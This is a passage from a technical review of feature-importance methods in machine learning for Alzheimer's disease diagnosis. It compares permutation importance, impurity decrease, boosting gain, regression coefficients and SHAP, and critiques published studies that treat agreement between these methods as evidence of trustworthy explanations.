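According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler dropped the error rate as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile when there were many features. They instead recommended the margin, which is the probability the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. Most authors now also compute the importance within each tree and average over the trees, whereas Breiman used the votes of the whole forest.

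Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended permutation importance beyond random forests. They shuffle the inputs to the finished model, so the method works for any classifier, and call the result model reliance. Their main definition is a ratio, the loss with the feature shuffled divided by the original loss. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means no reliance. The ratio is undefined for the scorecard, because its original error is zero. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference between the two losses, which is 0.5 for the scorecard.

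They also replaced the random shuffle with an estimate that gives each person the feature value of every other person in turn and averages the loss over all the pairs. For 747 people, this takes 557,262 predictions per feature. Another version takes only one prediction per person, because it splits the sample into halves and swaps the feature's values between them.

Dropping a column and retraining the model is a different procedure, which Burk and colleagues call leave-one-covariate-out. It compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either of them relies on the feature. If a researcher removes delayed recall, the retrained model can use another memory test instead.

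Permutation importance measures how important a feature is to one fitted model. A feature that looks unimportant in a poor model could be very important in a good one, so *Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, recommends checking the model's performance on held-out data first. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) classes permutation importance as a heuristic because it doesn't converge to a meaningful population quantity as the sample grows.

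### Accuracy, AUC or log loss

In the example above, H and A are unrelated to the diagnosis, so their expected importance is zero under any metric. The choice of metric matters when a feature is informative but rarely changes the predicted diagnosis.

Suppose instead that the scorecard's probabilities are correct, so that 80% of the people who score 0.80 have AD, 30% of those who score 0.30 have it, and so on. The cutoff for diagnosing AD is still 0.50. The table also includes log loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual group, so confident mistakes increase it greatly.

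| Metric | Before shuffling | Importance of M | Importance of H | Importance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.226 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Log loss | 0.538 | 0.251 | 0.089 | 0.015 |

A small hippocampus now raises the chance of AD, and the model uses it correctly. AUC and log loss reflect this, but accuracy doesn't, because hippocampal size never moves a person's predicted probability across 0.50.

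Unequal groups cause a second problem. If a model used one feature to separate the 704 healthy people in OASIS-3 perfectly from the 19 with MCI, shuffling that feature would leave the model detecting only about 3% of the MCI cases. Yet accuracy would fall by only 0.05, because nearly everyone is healthy and the model would still call most of them healthy. AUC would fall by 0.5, the same as with equal groups. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the choice of metric can be critical for imbalanced data.

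Sometimes a software default sets the metric without the user noticing. In the H2O machine-learning package, *Permutation Variable Importance* uses AUC by default for two groups and log loss for three or more. With these defaults, a researcher who moves from CN against AD to a three-way diagnosis would also switch metrics, and could no longer compare the sizes of the importances.

### Interactions count more than once

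Shuffling a feature also destroys its combinations with other features, as SLDS-LMU, a teaching group at LMU Munich, points out in its slides. Each feature's importance therefore includes the full value of every combination it is part of.

Unlike SHAP values, permutation importances don't add up to a meaningful total, so presenting them as percentages of a model's performance is misleading. For example, a model might diagnose AD only when a person has both failed recall and a small hippocampus, and always be right. If each problem affects half of people independently, shuffling either feature alone lowers accuracy by 0.25. Shuffling both lowers it by 0.375, which is less than the 0.50 sum of their separate importances.

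### Training data or held-out data

Researchers can shuffle a feature in the training data or in new data, and the resulting importances can differ greatly if the model has memorised its training set. Suppose a table includes each participant's scan number, which is unrelated to the diagnosis, and a decision tree splits on it until it labels every training participant correctly. If the two diagnostic groups are the same size, shuffling the scan number in the training data would cut accuracy from 1 to about 0.5. On new participants, the tree would be right about half the time both before and after the shuffle, so the importance would be about zero.

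The usual advice is to compute permutation importance on held-out data. SLDS-LMU's chapter *PFI* explains that training data make a model's error look too small, so a measure based on that error should not use them. Comparing results from training and held-out data is also useful because, according to scikit-learn, a feature that is important only in training may be causing the model to overfit.

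Fisher and colleagues allow the same data to both train a model and measure its reliance on a feature, provided the class of models isn't too complex. Under that condition, they prove a limit on how much the estimated reliance can differ from the true one for all models in the class at once. The result is more reassuring for a logistic regression with a dozen features than for a forest of 1,250 deep trees trained on a few hundred people.

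### How many shuffles

Permutation importance varies from one shuffle to the next. In the original scorecard example, where the model is always right, suppose there are eight people, one for each combination of M, H and A. The expected importance of M is 0.5, but a single shuffle gives exactly that only 51% of the time, and 46% of the time it gives 0.25 or 0.75. The variation shrinks as the group grows. With 800 people, the standard deviation between shuffles is about 0.018, which is small beside 0.5 but large enough to reorder features whose importances differ by 0.01.

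Default settings vary. In Debian's *_permutation_importance.py*, a copy of scikit-learn's source code, the default is five shuffles per feature. H2O's default is one.

The scikit-learn guide shuffles each feature 30 times in an example that predicts the progression of diabetes. A blood measurement ranks first, with an average importance of 0.204 and a standard deviation of 0.050, and body mass index ranks second, with 0.176 and 0.048. A single shuffle could easily reverse their order. The example lists only features whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Four features meet this threshold when the model is scored by the share of variance explained, but sex drops out when it is scored by average percentage error.

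Repeating the shuffle in step 2 more times reduces only the randomness that comes from shuffling. It doesn't show how much the model would have differed if it had been trained on other participants. To estimate that, Burk and colleagues describe refitting the model on repeated random splits of the data, and cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 splits.

### Negative importances

A negative importance means that the model did better with the feature shuffled, which often happens by chance. In the group of eight people, the original log loss is 0.341. One shuffle of H assigns all four small hippocampi to the four people who failed recall. The model then becomes more confident in its correct predictions, log loss falls to 0.164, and the importance of H for that shuffle is −0.177. The opposite shuffle gives +0.177, and the average over all shuffles is zero. A small negative average therefore usually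 indicates a useless feature.

A large negative value that persists over many shuffles is more serious. Fisher and colleagues explain that it can occur when the model has the direction of a relationship wrong. For example, a model might learn from one cohort that older people are more likely to have AD. If the AD patients in a second cohort are younger than its healthy volunteers, shuffling age improves the model's predictions there. Fisher and colleagues show that in many such cases a model that ignores the feature would do at least as well.

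H2O reports the absolute value of the difference, which hides this warning sign. A feature that worsens predictions can therefore rank as high as one that improves them.

### No explanation for one patient

Permutation importance requires shuffling a feature's values among patients, so it can't be computed from one patient's row alone. A researcher could instead replace the patient's value for that feature with other people's values, one at a time, and average the loss, which is how Fisher and colleagues build up their estimate for a whole group. Calculating the loss requires the patient's true diagnosis. Bloch and Friedrich's SHAP explanation for ADNI participant 027_S_1387 required only the model and the patient's measurements, so a clinic could have produced it before anyone knew that this patient would progress.

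Even with the diagnosis, permutation importance for a single patient would show how much a feature helped the model to be right about that patient, but not whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. AUC can't be calculated for one patient at all, because it compares people who have the outcome with people who don't.

### Impurity decrease in random forests

Model-native importances come from the fitted model itself and take almost no extra computing. For random forests, the usual measure is the mean decrease in impurity, also called Gini importance. With two diagnoses, the Gini impurity of a group is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people with AD. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when everyone has the same diagnosis. Each split in a tree divides a group into two that are purer on average than the original. The algorithm assigns this decrease in impurity to the feature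 used for the split, weighted by the share of people who reach that split. It then adds up the weighted decreases for each feature and averages them over the trees.

Suppose that, among the 100 invented participants from the TreeSHAP example, AD affects 90% of those who failed recall and have a small hippocampus, 50% of those who failed recall but don't have a small hippocampus, and 20% of those who passed recall. In total 51 have AD, so the impurity at the top of the tree is 0.4998. Splitting on recall reduces it to 0.3076, which gives recall a credit of 0.192. Splitting the people who failed recall by hippocampal size reduces it by a further 0.026, which is credited to hippocampal size.

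A tree that splits on the hippocampus first makes the same predictions as one that splits on recall first, but its importances are 0.125 for the hippocampus and 0.093 for recall, which reverses the ranking. Permutation importance would be identical for the two trees because it depends only on their predictions. If both features were available, the algorithm would split on recall first because that reduces impurity more. In a forest, though, recall isn't always available at the first split, so some trees start with the hippocampus.

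### The bias towards features with many values

Impurity decrease also tends to be higher for features that can be split in many places. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues showed this with simulated data in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). Each of their 1,000 datasets had 120 cases, a binary outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. No feature was related to the outcome, so their importances should have been equal. Instead, Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories.

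The cause is similar to running many statistical tests and keeping the best result. The tree tries every possible split of a feature and uses the one that separates the groups best. A feature with two categories can be split in one way, one with four unordered categories in seven ways, and one with 20 in more than half a million. With that many splits, some will seem to separate the groups well just by chance.

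In a second simulation, Strobl and colleagues made the outcome depend only on the two-category feature. The outcome occurred in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other, but Gini importance still did not distinguish this feature from the irrelevant ones.

This matters for Alzheimer's data because the features differ widely in their number of values. A tree can split the ApoE4 count in only two places, but it can split a brain volume that differs in each of 800 people in 799 places. Impurity decrease will therefore tend to rank MRI volumes too high and ApoE4 too low. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) reports a related bias among genetic features towards variants whose rarer form is relatively common, and presents a corrected version of the measure that removes both biases and is almost as fast to compute.

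The scikit-learn guide describes permutation importance as free of the bias towards features with many values. Strobl and colleagues' results support this only on average. Over many datasets, the permutation importances of their useless features averaged about zero. But the importances varied more from one dataset to the next for features with many categories, so in a single study a useless feature with many categories could outrank the informative one.

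With the 30% and 70% rates, a standard forest's unscaled permutation importance ranked the right feature first in 93% of datasets. When the link was weaker, with rates of 45% and 55%, it did so in 19%, no better than picking one of the five features at random. A forest that chose its splits with a statistical test and grew its trees on subsamples drawn without replacement ranked the right feature first in 99% and 37% of datasets, respectively.

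Another limitation of impurity decrease is that it is calculated entirely from the training data. The scan number in the memorised tree would receive a high importance, and the measure has no held-out version that could be used to detect this.

### Gain, cover and split count in boosting

XGBoost's *Feature importance*, a page for R users, defines three of the importance measures built into boosted trees. Gain is a feature's share of the total improvement that all splits made to the model during training. Cover reflects the number of people the feature's splits affect. Frequency is the feature's share of all splits.

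The two small trees show how much these can differ. The table uses impurity decrease in place of XGBoost's own measure of improvement.

| Measure | Recall-first tree: recall | Recall-first tree: hippocampus | Hippocampus-first tree: recall | Hippocampus-first tree: hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| Average gain per split | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.125 |
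| Split count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average cover | 100 people | 50 people | 50 people | 100 people |

In the hippocampus-first tree, recall ranks first by split count but not by any other measure. It appears twice because each branch needs its own split on recall.

Split count is a particularly poor measure of the importance of a feature like ApoE4. ApoE4 has only two cut points, so a path can split on it at most twice, while a boosted model can split on a continuous volume many times to make small corrections. Total and average gain can disagree for the same reason. If a model splits ten times on a volume with a gain of 2 each, and once on ApoE4 with a gain of 10, the volume has the higher total gain (20 versus 10), but ApoE4 has the higher average gain (10 versus 2).

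With three diagnoses, XGBoost grows separate trees for each class and calculates importances across all of them unless the user selects the trees for one class. Features that separate AD from everyone else may dominate the pooled ranking, making it a poor guide to the features that identify MCI.

### Coefficients in logistic regression

In a logistic regression, the model's own measure of a feature's importance is the size of its coefficient. Unlike the tree measures, the coefficient also shows the direction of the effect by its sign, but its size depends on the feature's units.

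Suppose delayed recall has a coefficient of −0.125 per point and hippocampal volume has a coefficient of −0.4 per cubic centimetre, so hippocampal volume appears more important. If the researcher records the volume in cubic millimetres instead, its coefficient becomes −0.0004 and recall appears far more important, although every prediction stays the same. For this reason, the documentation for XGBoost, which can also fit linear models, advises putting features on the same scale before ranking them.

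The usual solution is to measure each feature in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 4 points for recall and 1 cubic centimetre for hippocampal volume, the standardised coefficients are −0.5 and −0.4, and recall ranks first. The ranking then depends on how much the participants vary. If a study recruits only people with poor memory, and the standard deviation of their recall scores is 2 points, the same effect per point gives a standardised coefficient of −0.25, and hippocampal volume ranks first.

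Scaling can also change the model itself. Many logistic regressions include a penalty that shrinks large coefficients. A volume in cubic centimetres needs a coefficient a thousand times larger than the same volume in cubic millimetres does, so the penalty shrinks that coefficient more.

### One label for different calculations

A chart titled "feature importance" could show any of these quantities, and the software's labels often don't specify which. In scikit-learn's random forests, the "feature_importances_" attribute contains the impurity decrease. In LightGBM, the attribute of the same name contains split counts by default, and total gain only if the user requests it. LightGBM's plotting function labels the axis "Feature importance" in both cases unless the user changes the label.

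XGBoost's default importance measure depends on which function is used. The "get_score" function returns split counts, according to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, while the scikit-learn-style interface returns gain, according to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*. ELI5, a Python package for explaining models, also uses gain for XGBoost.

Even the more specific names "gain" and "weight" have different meanings in XGBoost's Python and R functions. "Gain" is the average gain per split in Python and a share of the total gain in R. "Weight" is the number of splits in Python and the coefficient of a linear model in R.

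These differences matter most when a study uses several algorithms, as Guillén and Frias-Martinez did for their eight tasks. At the default settings, "feature_importances_" could give gain for some of the eight models, split counts for others and impurity decrease for the rest. A feature's rank might then differ between two tasks only because importance was measured differently.

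## The view that agreement and stability justify trust

SHAP and permutation importance work so differently that matching rankings seem unlikely to be a coincidence, so some researchers treat agreement as a reason to trust an explanation. A ranking could be an artefact of the explanation method, the algorithm that built the model or the people in the sample. If the same features rank highest when researchers change each of these in turn, an artefact is less likely.

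Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* that agreement between attribution methods can be evidence of a meaningful signal rather than an artifact of a single method. Guillén and Frias-Martinez extend the argument to different stages of the disease and to forecasts. They think clinicians need explanations that stay consistent across these tasks, and that researchers should measure this consistency instead of judging SHAP plots by eye.

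### Eight models of the NACC data

Guillén and Frias-Martinez trained four models to diagnose a person's current state and four to predict the person's state four years after the first visit. Each set covers CN against AD, CN against MCI, MCI against AD, and all three groups together. The diagnostic models had data from up to about 187,000 visits, while the prognostic models had at most about 4,700 cases.

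Each person's visits all went into either the training set or the test set. To balance the groups, the researchers added synthetic cases to the training data only. Accuracy on the test set ranged from 0.895 to 0.986 for diagnosis and from 0.814 to 0.926 for prognosis.

For each model, they compared the SHAP ranking with a second ranking that they call "feature importance".

| Model | Rho | Rho, shared top-ten features only | Tau | Top-10 Jaccard | Share of top ten in common |
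|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN vs AD, diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| CN vs AD, prognosis | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| CN vs MCI, diagnosis | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| CN vs MCI, prognosis | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| MCI vs AD, diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| MCI vs AD, prognosis | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Three groups, diagnosis | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
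| Three groups, prognosis | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

Rho ranges from 0.50 to 0.95, which Guillén and Frias-Martinez describe as medium to high coherence. They also conclude that the two rankings match more closely in prognostic models, which is true of the three comparisons between two groups but not of the three-group models.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Two top-ten lists that share all ten features have a Jaccard index of 1, but the table gives 0.43 and 0.67 for two such pairs. Lists that share half their features have an index of 0.33, but the table gives 0.82. Two untied rankings of the same features also can't have a rho of 0.95 and a tau of 0.48. Some values may be in the wrong rows, or the columns may use different sets of features. The table supports a general finding of moderate to strong agreement better than it supports comparisons between rows.

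Restricting the comparison to features in both top-ten lists raises rho from 0.50 to 0.95 for the diagnosis of MCI against AD. The stated reason is that agreement on the most influential features matters most for confidence in the model. But the restriction can leave out the disagreement a clinician would most want to know about, as with FAQ in the invented five-feature ranking. A fairer comparison would keep every feature that appears in either list and assign rank eleven in the other list if the feature is missing there.

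Including every feature can also make agreement look better than it is. The first and third models in the table use 37 columns. Eight are ratings of cognition or daily function, and the other 29 record details such as the visit form, the test language and the availability of genetic data. If both methods ranked the eight ratings above everything else but otherwise ordered the columns at random, the expected rho would be about 0.51. The reported values of 0.60 and 0.54 could therefore reflect little more than both methods ranking clinical ratings above administrative columns.

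### Which feature importance the study used

Guillén and Frias-Martinez describe their feature importance in two conflicting ways. In their methods section, they call it a model-agnostic measure, typically computed by shuffling one feature at a time. Elsewhere they call it "embedded" in the algorithm. They take its agreement with SHAP as a sign that SHAP reflects what the model learned.

The plots came from PyCaret, a Python library that automates model building. PyCaret's documentation lists the feature importance plot and permutation importance as separate options in separate functions. A newer reference page describes permutation importance as working on any model, "not just trees", and as replacing the "legacy" feature importance plot. This implies that the older plot took its scores from the fitted model.

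The study therefore probably compared SHAP with model-native importance, so its correlations are not evidence that SHAP agrees with permutation importance. The model-native measure also probably changed from model to model, because XGBoost, LightGBM and extra trees have different defaults. Bloch and Friedrich did compare SHAP with permutation importance, on data with many correlated brain volumes.

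The change of measure complicates the study's next comparison, between diagnosis and prognosis.

| Groups | Algorithm for diagnosis | Algorithm for prognosis | Rho, feature importance | Rho, SHAP | Top-10 Jaccard, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN vs AD | XGBoost | LightGBM | −0.26 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| CN vs MCI | XGBoost | Extra trees | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| MCI vs AD | XGBoost | Extra trees | −0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
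| Three groups | Extra trees | Extra trees | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The correlation between the SHAP rankings ranges from 0.39 to 0.91. The abstract gives a range of 0.61 to 0.94, which leaves out the result for CN against MCI, the comparison most relevant to early detection.

In the only comparison that used the same algorithm twice, feature importance was more stable than SHAP. SHAP appears much more stable overall, because feature importance correlations run from −0.60 to 1.00. But when the algorithm changed, the feature importance plot probably switched from gain to split count or impurity decrease, while SHAP kept roughly the same meaning.

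The feature importance correlations also appear to be calculated from very few features. For CN against AD, the rho of −0.26 and the reported tau of −0.20 are both possible with exactly six features, which is about how many the two top-ten lists share. With six features, random rankings would give a rho of −0.26 or lower about a third of the time.

Guillén and Frias-Martinez report two further signs of stability. Every shared feature had the same SHAP direction in diagnosis and prognosis, and mean absolute SHAP changed by less than 0.03 on average. That average covers all the shared features, so it can stay small even when an important feature changes a lot, if most of the others barely affect the model. The average may also mix log-odds with probabilities, since the algorithms differ.

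They also compared SHAP rankings between stages of the disease. Among the diagnostic models, the ranking for CN against AD had a rho of 0.92 with the ranking for MCI against AD, but only 0.49 with the ranking for CN against MCI. For the prognostic models, these figures were 0.79 and −0.14. They attribute the negative value to the weak and varied signs of early disease, not to a fault in the explanations. They may be right, but then no correlation, however low, would count against the explanations, even though high ones are taken to support them. The comparison would test the explanations only if researchers stated beforehand which rankings should agree.

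### SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Brima and colleagues compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. It starts from a reference input, moves all the features towards the patient's values in small steps and measures how sensitive the model's output is to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the patient's input, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. As in SHAP, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and a reference output.

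The researchers trained their models on data from ADNI (6,479 MRI scans with matching clinical records) and tested them externally on data from OASIS-3 (1,703 scans and records). The network for clinical data used seven features, including MMSE score, age, education and ApoE4. The SHAP and Integrated Gradients feature rankings correlated with a rho of 0.94 on ADNI and 0.96 on OASIS-3, and MMSE ranked first in both cohorts.

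With seven features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a rho of 0.96. Only 7 of the 5,040 possible orders are at least that close to a given ranking, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. It is more likely that the methods agree because they are closely related. If a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, both methods give the weight times the feature's distance from its reference value, so they must agree exactly when both use the average person as the reference. A match between SHAP and permutation importance would be more informative, because permutation importance also depends on the true diagnoses.

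The agreement did not weaken when the model performed worse. The clinical-data model's AUC for three groups fell from 0.879 on ADNI to 0.798 on OASIS-3, and for CN against MCI it fell from 0.903 to 0.563, close to chance. Two methods can describe a model in the same way even when its predictions are poor, so a clinician can't tell from a high correlation between them that the model is failing.

MMSE ranked first in both cohorts, but the same trained network produced both rankings, so their agreement is also weaker support than two independent studies would provide. The order of the less important features within each diagnosis changed between cohorts, so Brima and colleagues claim only that the leading cognitive signal was stable.

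### Consensus between selection methods

Researchers can also use agreement to choose which features go into a model. Cantaş Türkiş (2026) tested this in *Explainable machine learning for the prediction of Alzheimer's disease-related cognitive impairment*. The data covered 242 cognitively normal and 91 impaired people, with 130 candidate features, mostly proteins in cerebrospinal fluid.

LASSO and Boruta were each used to select a subset of the features. LASSO fits a regression with a penalty that sets the weakest coefficients to zero, and it kept 16 features. Boruta adds shuffled copies of the features, trains random forests and keeps the original features that prove more important than the copies, which left 25. Twelve features were on both lists, whereas two random selections of those sizes would share about three.

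This consensus set was smaller than the others but predicted impairment about as well. The best AUC on the test data was 0.954 with the consensus features, 0.958 with the LASSO features and 0.945 with the Boruta features, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The consensus list left out phosphorylated tau, which Boruta kept and LASSO dropped. Phosphorylated tau averaged 83 pg/mL in impaired people and 56 pg/mL in the others. LASSO kept total tau, and it often keeps only one of two correlated features. A marker can therefore be left off a consensus list because another marker carries similar information.

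Cantaş Türkiş also compared SHAP with the coefficients of a logistic regression on the 12 features and found a rank correlation (rho) of 0.993, which means the two rankings differed only by one swap of adjacent features. This agreement was almost guaranteed, because SHAP values for a logistic regression in log-odds are essentially its coefficients times each person's distance from the average, and the typical distance is similar for most features after standardisation.

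The analysis used a single split of the data and a fixed random seed, so other researchers can repeat it exactly. But the analysis doesn't show whether a different sample of people would produce the same 12 features.

### Other algorithms and other samples

In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) examined whether SHAP rankings depend on the type of model. They trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI data, with similar accuracies of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.91. The top feature in all three models was the sum of a person's Clinical Dementia Rating scores, which are close to the diagnosis itself, but the order of the features below it differed between models.

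Some of the difference could come from the samples rather than the algorithms. The tree and XGBoost used data on 2,422 people, but the network couldn't handle missing values, so it used only the 737 with complete records.

Lin and Fukuyama also grouped people by their SHAP values from XGBoost and found two clusters of AD patients. The dementia rating contributed more to the predictions in one cluster, and MMSE more in the other. They suggest that patients in the two clusters might benefit from different treatments. However, the clusters were not clearly separate in the neural network's SHAP values, so the case for treating these patients differently depends largely on one algorithm.

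An earlier study dealt with variation between training samples. In *A robust framework to investigate the reliability and stability*, Lombardi, Diacono and colleagues (2022) trained random forests on ten cognitive and functional scores from 6,285 ADNI visits. To classify each person, they drew 100 training samples of 500 visits per diagnosis from everyone else's visits and averaged the predictions of the resulting forests.

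Averaging over so many samples should make a prediction less dependent on any one of them. But Lombardi and colleagues do not report how much the SHAP values changed from one sample to the next. Their similarity results compare different people, or the same person at the first and last visits. SHAP values changed least in people who stayed healthy and most in healthy people who later developed AD. This pattern is sensible, but it arises partly because SHAP values depend on test scores, which change as people decline.

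Their results also show that explanations can be as consistent for wrong diagnoses as for right ones. The forests classified 20.8% of MCI visits as normal, and the average SHAP ranking for those visits closely resembled the ranking for people who really were normal.

### Methods that err together

The argument from agreement depends on the methods making independent errors. Suppose each of two methods has a 20% chance of putting a useless feature in its top ten. If their errors are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. If their errors have the same cause, both will do so 20% of the time, and the second method adds no evidence.

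Stability across samples has the same weakness. The bias that Strobl and colleagues found in Gini importance recurs from one dataset to the next, so repeating the analysis would only make the wrong ranking look more convincing.

Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that agreement between two methods can't establish that either describes the model correctly. Even features with similar SHAP values can act differently. Oh compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the patient's other values, then labels how it acts, such as whether other features strengthen its effect, make it redundant or reverse it. On eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with almost identical SHAP values received different labels. For example, failed recall and a small hippocampus could each have a SHAP value of 0.10, even if one raises the predicted risk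 by itself and the other does so only in combination with other features.

Supporters of the view can reply that this is a reason to choose methods with different weaknesses. If impurity decrease in the training data and permutation importance in held-out data both rank a feature first, memorisation of the training data is an unlikely cause. Researchers can also add a column of random numbers to the data. If both methods rank it above real features, their agreement is no reason to trust the rankings. Boruta applies the same idea with shuffled copies of the real features.

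### Comparing each method with itself

SHAP and permutation importance can rank features differently because they measure different things or because each ranking is noisy. To distinguish these causes, researchers need to know how much each method's ranking varies between runs.

In the scikit-learn diabetes example, a single shuffle would reverse the order of the top two features about 34% of the time, if the variation between shuffles is bell-shaped and independent. Two researchers who each shuffled once, using the same method on the same model, would disagree about the top feature in about 45% of cases. When each importance is an average over 30 shuffles, the order reverses about 1% of the time.

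The same reasoning applies to whole rankings. Suppose SHAP rankings from repeated runs correlate at 0.80 with each other, and permutation rankings at 0.70. Even if both methods measured the same thing, noise would limit the expected correlation between them to about √(0.80 × 0.70), or 0.75. A correlation of 0.40 would then be evidence of a real difference between the methods, but 0.72 would not.

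Which steps to repeat depends on the comparison. If both methods explain one fitted model, the relevant noise comes from the random shuffles in permutation importance and the feature coalitions that Kernel SHAP samples. The error bars in PyCaret's newer permutation plot cover only the shuffles, with ten repeats by default. If the rankings come from two separate studies, the baseline must also include the variation from retraining the model with new random seeds and on new samples of people.

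Guillén and Frias-Martinez give each correlation as a single number, with no such baseline. The rho of 0.50 for distinguishing MCI from AD could therefore reflect a real difference between SHAP and the model's own importance scores, or ordinary variation in either ranking.

### Averaging models before explaining them

When rankings change from one training run to the next, researchers can train many models and either average their importances, or average their predictions and explain the combined model. Paillard and colleagues show that these procedures give different results, and that combining the models first is usually better.

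Their reason is that importance scores contain the models' own errors. Averaging the scores smooths out random variation, but it leaves in the error that comes from each model predicting poorly. A combined model predicts better, so there is less of that error to begin with. Paillard and colleagues derive the size of the gain for the method that drops a feature and retrains the model, with squared error as the loss. Apart from sampling noise, the error of the averaged scores shrinks by this factor:

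ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

B is the number of models, and ρ is the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so combining the models first removes almost half the error. If the models are nearly identical, it removes almost none of the error.

The gain is smaller for permutation importance. The same model makes the predictions before and after the shuffle, so most of its error cancels out in the subtraction.

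For SHAP, averaging the models before taking absolute values can give a different result from averaging each model's absolute values. Suppose two equally accurate models give a patient's amygdala volume attributions of +0.10 and −0.10. In a model that averages their predicted probabilities, the attribution is 0 because the two cancel. Averaging the absolute values from the separate models gives 0.10, which makes amygdala volume look important even though the models disagree about whether it raises or lowers the patient's predicted risk.

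Paillard and colleagues tested their approach on blood proteins from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained ten LightGBM models to predict body mass index from 50 proteins. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, while the separate models averaged 54%. Its importance scores were also clearer for two proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, that earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. When the researchers instead averaged the separate models' importance scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

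This is stronger evidence than stability alone, because other research had linked these proteins to body fat. Paillard and colleagues also used simulated data with known relevant features and a breast cancer dataset with known driver genes. In both, they identified more of the right features when they combined the models first.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If every model learns from the same cohort and diagnostic labels, the combined model will reproduce any bias in that cohort or those labels more consistently than a single model would. The explanation also applies only to the combined model, so a clinic that uses one of the ten models would need an explanation of that model.

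## The view that the two methods answer different questions

SHAP measures changes in a model's output and permutation importance measures changes in its error, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. On this view, a gap between a feature's two ranks provides information about the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that importance methods have different interpretations, so researchers need to choose a method that suits their question.

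### Deriving the difference in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts a person's future memory score by multiplying each feature by its fitted weight *b*, then adding the results and a constant. The real score is also a weighted sum, plus random noise, but each feature's true weight is *t*. The features are independent, and the loss is squared error.

A feature's SHAP value is then *b*(*x* − μ), where *x* is the person's value and μ is the average value. Averaging the absolute values over everyone gives

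Mean absolute SHAP = |*b*| × E|*x* − μ|

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a person's value and the mean. The true weight *t* does not appear in the formula.

For permutation importance, let *e* be the model's original error for a person (the real score minus the prediction), and let *x̃* be the value that the shuffle puts in place of *x*. The error after shuffling is *e* + *b*(*x* − *x̃*). Squaring this, averaging over people and subtracting the original squared error leaves

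PI = 2*b* × E[*e*(*x* − *x̃*)] + *b*² × E[(*x* − *x̃*)²]

The second average is 2σ², where σ² is the feature's variance, because *x* and *x̃* are independent draws from the same distribution. The first average is (*t* − *b*)σ², because the error still contains the part of the feature's effect that the model got wrong. Therefore

PI = 2*b*(*t* − *b*)σ² + 2*b*²σ² = 2*bt*σ²

Permutation importance depends on both weights, so features with the same mean absolute SHAP can have very different permutation importances. Every feature in this table is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so its mean absolute deviation is about 0.80.

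| Feature | Fitted weight *b* | True weight *t* | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, fitted correctly | 3 | 3 | 2.39 | 18 |
| Weak, fitted correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Overfitted | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Underused | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Fitted in the wrong direction | 1 | −1 | 0.80 | −2 |

The overfitted feature has no real relationship with the outcome, but the model learned one from chance patterns in its training data. This feature changes the predictions as much as the weak, correctly fitted feature does, so SHAP ranks the two equally. Its permutation importance is zero because the model predicts no better with the feature's real values than with shuffled ones.

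The first two rows show that the methods also differ in scale when the model is right. One feature has three times the weight of the other and three times the mean absolute SHAP value, but nine times the permutation importance, because permutation importance is proportional to the square of the weight. In a chart of only these two features, the stronger one would have 75% of the total by SHAP and 90% by permutation importance. Both methods would still rank the features in the same order, so the difference in percentages would not be a real disagreement.

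In an example from Burk and colleagues with simulated data, two of the features had true weights of 2 and 1 and equal variances. For a model that had learned the weights perfectly, the formula predicts permutation importances of about 1.6 and 0.4, measured as the loss in the share of variance explained. With XGBoost, the researchers obtained 1.62 and 0.38. The ratio of the importances was therefore roughly 4:1, compared with 2:1 for the weights, although XGBoost is not a linear model.

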